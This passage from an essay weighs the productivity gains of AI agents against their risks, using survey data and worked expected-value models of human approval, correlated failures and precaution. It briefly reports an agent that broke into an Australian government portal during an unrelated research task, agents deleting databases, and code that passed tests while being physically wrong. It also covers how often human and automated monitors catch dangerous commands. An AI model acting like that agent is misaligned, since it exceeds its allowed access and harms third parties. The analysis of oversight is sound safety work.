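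Speed can also rise more than value. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of several days, even though the project hardly needed one. The sample was far from random, since about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

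### Why much more code becomes a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the same loss at each stage of production. It matches each of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had AI coding tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

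| Output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The paper's explanation is that AI speeds up some stages while people still limit others, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified model with one stage and equal weights, output *Y* depends on AI-assisted work *A* and human work *H* like this:

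*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *A* to 2.8 raises *Y* to 1.24, but raising *A* without limit raises *Y* only to 1.26, because the human work has hardly become any easier to replace. The equal weights are invented, but any fixed weights produce a similar ceiling. The ceiling rises only when people also work faster or when agents take over the later stages, where mistakes are most likely to reach someone else.

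Released software benefits people only once they use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users needed longer to find them.

These data miss software that a company builds for itself, which could be a large part of the benefit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much money this saved or whether the replacements work. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect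 on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Agents were not yet in wide use for most of that period.

### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists report a similar mixture of saved time and new backlogs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

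Among respondents who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it verifying AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

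The seven-hour estimate is probably too high for scientists in general. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was saving them time. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI. These problems don't cast much doubt on the backlog, because respondents had little reason to invent it.

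Agents have done some of their most impressive work in mathematics, where results are easiest to check because a computer can test each step of a formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. A predicted protein function is harder to check, because someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

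Even in computational science, passing tests may not be enough to show that a program is correct. Malo and colleagues describe a project in which a physicist supervised a coding agent as it wrote scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one of the calculations was physically invalid. The agent had done a lot of useful work, but an organisation that left out the physicist to save money would have ended up with an incorrect program.

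### Expected costs and benefits

The simplest way to weigh a benefit against a risk is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. This assumes that one can estimate the probabilities, measure everything in the same units and let gains in one place make up for losses in another. Malo and colleagues use this approach to compare buying software with building it, and they count the costs of writing and verifying the code and the expected cost of failure.

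Suppose an agent saves *b* = $50 per task but has a chance *p* of 1 in 2,000 of causing a loss *L* of $200,000, perhaps by deleting a customer database. The average net benefit per task is

*b* − *pL* = 50 − 200,000/2,000 = −$50

The agent saves money on 1,999 tasks out of 2,000 and still isn't worth using. Now suppose that a person approves each task's risky steps at a cost *c* of $10 and catches a share *k* = 80% of the losses. The net benefit becomes

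*b* − *c* − (1 − *k*)*pL* = 50 − 10 − 0.2 × 100 = +$20

The best choice changes with the probability of a loss.

| Chance of a loss per task | Net benefit without approval | Net benefit with approval | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $40 | $38 | No approval |
| 1 in 16,000 | $37.50 | $37.50 | Either |
| 1 in 4,000 | $0 | $30 | Approval |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$50 | $20 | Approval |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$150 | $0 | Approval, or no agent |
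| 1 in 500 | −$350 | −$40 | No agent |

The approval step is worth paying for when *p* is above 1 in 16,000, because it then prevents more than $10 of expected loss. If *p* is above 1 in 1,000, the agent loses money even with approval.

The result in this example depends mostly on the 80% catch rate. At a 1 in 2,000 chance, the reviewer must catch at least 60% of losses for the agent to break even. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the net benefit would be −$46.40, hardly better than with no approval at all. An automated check that blocked 89%, as Anthropic's did, would raise the net benefit to $29 at the same cost. The catch rate may also fall as agents produce more work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer dropped from 39% to 21%.

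### Where the calculation breaks down

In practice, nobody knows *p*. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a serious loss, the chance of one per task could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using a standard 95% limit. A company that wanted to drop the approval step would need about 12,000 tasks without a serious loss to show that the chance was below 1 in 4,000, the break-even point for an agent working without approval. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the company would have to run 160 tasks a day to finish before the next model arrived. Applying the results to the new model would mean assuming, without testing, that it was at least as safe.

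Averages also don't show whether losses come one at a time or all at once. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a year with the approval step. It saves $4 million after paying for approvals and expects ten losses costing $2 million in total. If the losses are independent, the company will have more than 20 of them, and so lose money overall, in only about one year in 600.

But all the agents may be copies of one model with one hidden flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that every task fails at once, costing $20 billion. The expected loss is still $2 million, but the company now faces a small chance of ruin that no reserve fund could cover. Real failures probably fall between these extremes. A company can reduce the danger by using different models or by giving a new version to a few users first, but the simple formula gives the same result with or without these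 precautions.

The formula also ignores who bears the loss. Suppose that the agent's user would bear $10,000 of the $200,000 loss and strangers would bear the rest. At a 1 in 2,000 chance, the user's expected loss is $5, so the user gains $45 per task without approval and $39 with it. A self-interested user will therefore skip the approval step, although doing so turns a combined gain of $20 per task for everyone affected into a loss of $50. Making the user or the developer liable for the whole loss would correct this if the victim can discover which agent was responsible, which Services Australia could not have done on its own. Strangers can also benefit, as when a company passes its savings on to customers, and a user will undervalue those benefits too.

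Whether an agent's benefits outweigh the risk of a catastrophe depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely the catastrophe is. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of $100,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected cost of $100. A project worth $10,000 fails under the first estimate and passes under the second, but no test of an agent can distinguish the two probabilities. Some losses are also hard to put in dollars. If many people die or a society permanently loses control of its institutions, savings elsewhere do not compensate the victims, and nobody can learn from the mistake and do better next time.

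### Comparing agents with people

People also delete databases, so it might be fair to judge an agent by whether it does less harm than the person who would otherwise do the job. Suppose a human worker has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the same $200,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $40 per task. Without approval, the agent saves $50 per task but adds $60 of expected loss, so switching costs $10. With approval, the agent's expected loss is $20, half the human's, and switching gains $60.

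Comparing agents with people is useful because it stops us from holding agents to a standard that nobody meets. However, it assumes that a person would otherwise have done the task. Much of the extra code in the study by Demirer and colleagues would probably not exist without AI, so the alternative is to do nothing and take no risk. The comparison also assumes that agents and people make similar mistakes. A careless employee can only do so much work in a day, whereas a flaw in a model can appear in thousands of places within an hour. Comparing them task by task would miss this difference, so the comparison should also include the largest loss each could cause before someone stepped in.

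### Waiting when harm is permanent

Precaution gives extra weight to harm that cannot be undone. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The words "cost-effective" matter because a stricter rule that forbade any action with a conceivable disaster would forbid nearly everything, including some measures meant to prevent disasters.

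The best argument for precaution is that waiting can provide information. For example, an agent might earn $10 million in each of the next two years but have a 10% chance of causing $150 million of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of $20 million − $15 million = $5 million. If a year of study would reveal whether the danger was real, the owner could wait and release the agent in the second year only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million. Waiting is better, even though immediate release is profitable on average.

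This reasoning holds only if the owner learns something during the wait. If the year of study would reveal nothing, the owner would do better to release the agent at once. A pause to answer a specific question or make a specific repair, like OpenAI's in September, is therefore easier to justify than one with no such purpose. The reasoning is also weak when people can easily undo the damage, as when an agent works on a copy of a project.

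### Matching autonomy to the stakes

A company can let an agent work freely on tasks where mistakes do little harm and require approval for the rest. Suppose that in the original example, 5% of tasks account for 90% of the expected loss. Approving only those tasks costs an average of 50 cents per task instead of $10 and prevents 80% of the $90 expected loss they account for, so the net benefit is $21.50, slightly better than approving everything. The larger gain could come from reviewers examining each request more carefully, since they would have a twentieth as many. If they then prevented 95% of that $90 loss, the net benefit would rise to $35.

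He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. This approach depends on sorting tasks correctly beforehand, and a task's name can be a poor guide to its risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian portal had been assigned research on medical spending, which sounds harmless. The possible harm depends on everything the agent can reach, so limiting its access is usually more reliable than labeling its tasks.

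Asking for approval on a harmless task wastes $10, while letting a dangerous one through may cost $200,000. A company that is unsure how to sort a task should therefore lean towards requiring approval, at least until it has enough experience to justify requiring it less often.

### How much autonomy to allow

Opponents of full autonomy, such as Mitchell and colleagues, can argue that agents keep most of their value under light supervision. In the worked example, requiring approval gives up a fifth of the saving and removes four-fifths of the expected loss. The growth at the company studied by He and colleagues came while people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes. When a harm would be permanent and nobody knows its probability, keeping a person who can refuse an action gives up little for the protection it provides. The argument is much weaker if that person approves everything. Supervision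 will also require more of people's time as agents take on jobs that run overnight or involve thousands of steps.

Others prefer to deploy agents step by step, as OpenAI says it does, because only use can show how often agents fail. Suppose a company first limits its agent to tasks where the worst loss is $2,000. If 1 task in 2,000 causes a loss, 12,000 tasks would cause about six losses, costing $12,000 in total, and would save $600,000. The company would learn that the agent was too unreliable for riskier work while still making money. This is the most practical approach for ordinary business use. But an agent may behave differently when it has more access, and a clean record on small tasks is little evidence about failures that can happen only on large ones.

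A third group holds that delay is the greater danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that it could have prevented, and that preventing such AI is a form of murder. Even if one rejects that comparison, a patient's death because a treatment came a year late is as serious as a death caused by a faulty agent. But the first death causes no scandal and appears in no incident report, so institutions that answer only for visible accidents will tend to be too cautious.

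The size of this cost depends on how much a pause really delays. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. If a two-week pause made the whole of that yearly saving arrive two weeks late, it would cost

1,150,000 × 2/52 ≈ 44,000 lives

That would be a terrible consequence of a software repair. But the survey by Codreanu and colleagues gives reason to think the true figure is far lower. Where laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, a two-week gap in new ones may delay treatments very little, since trials, factories and clinics would keep working in the meantime.

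The same figures can also be used to argue for a pause. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so even if a pause led to the full 44,000 deaths, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 18,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that delaying technology prevents an enormous number of future lives, but that someone who counts all future lives equally should still accept a delay of millions of years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Nobody can measure whether a given pause lowers the risk by 1 in 18,000 or raises it by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

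The case against delay is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Keeping a diagnostic agent out of hospitals for years could do serious harm, particularly if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the available doctors. But asking someone to approve the deletion of a live database delays the work by only a few minutes, and keeping a training run off the internet doesn't have to delay any patient's treatment.
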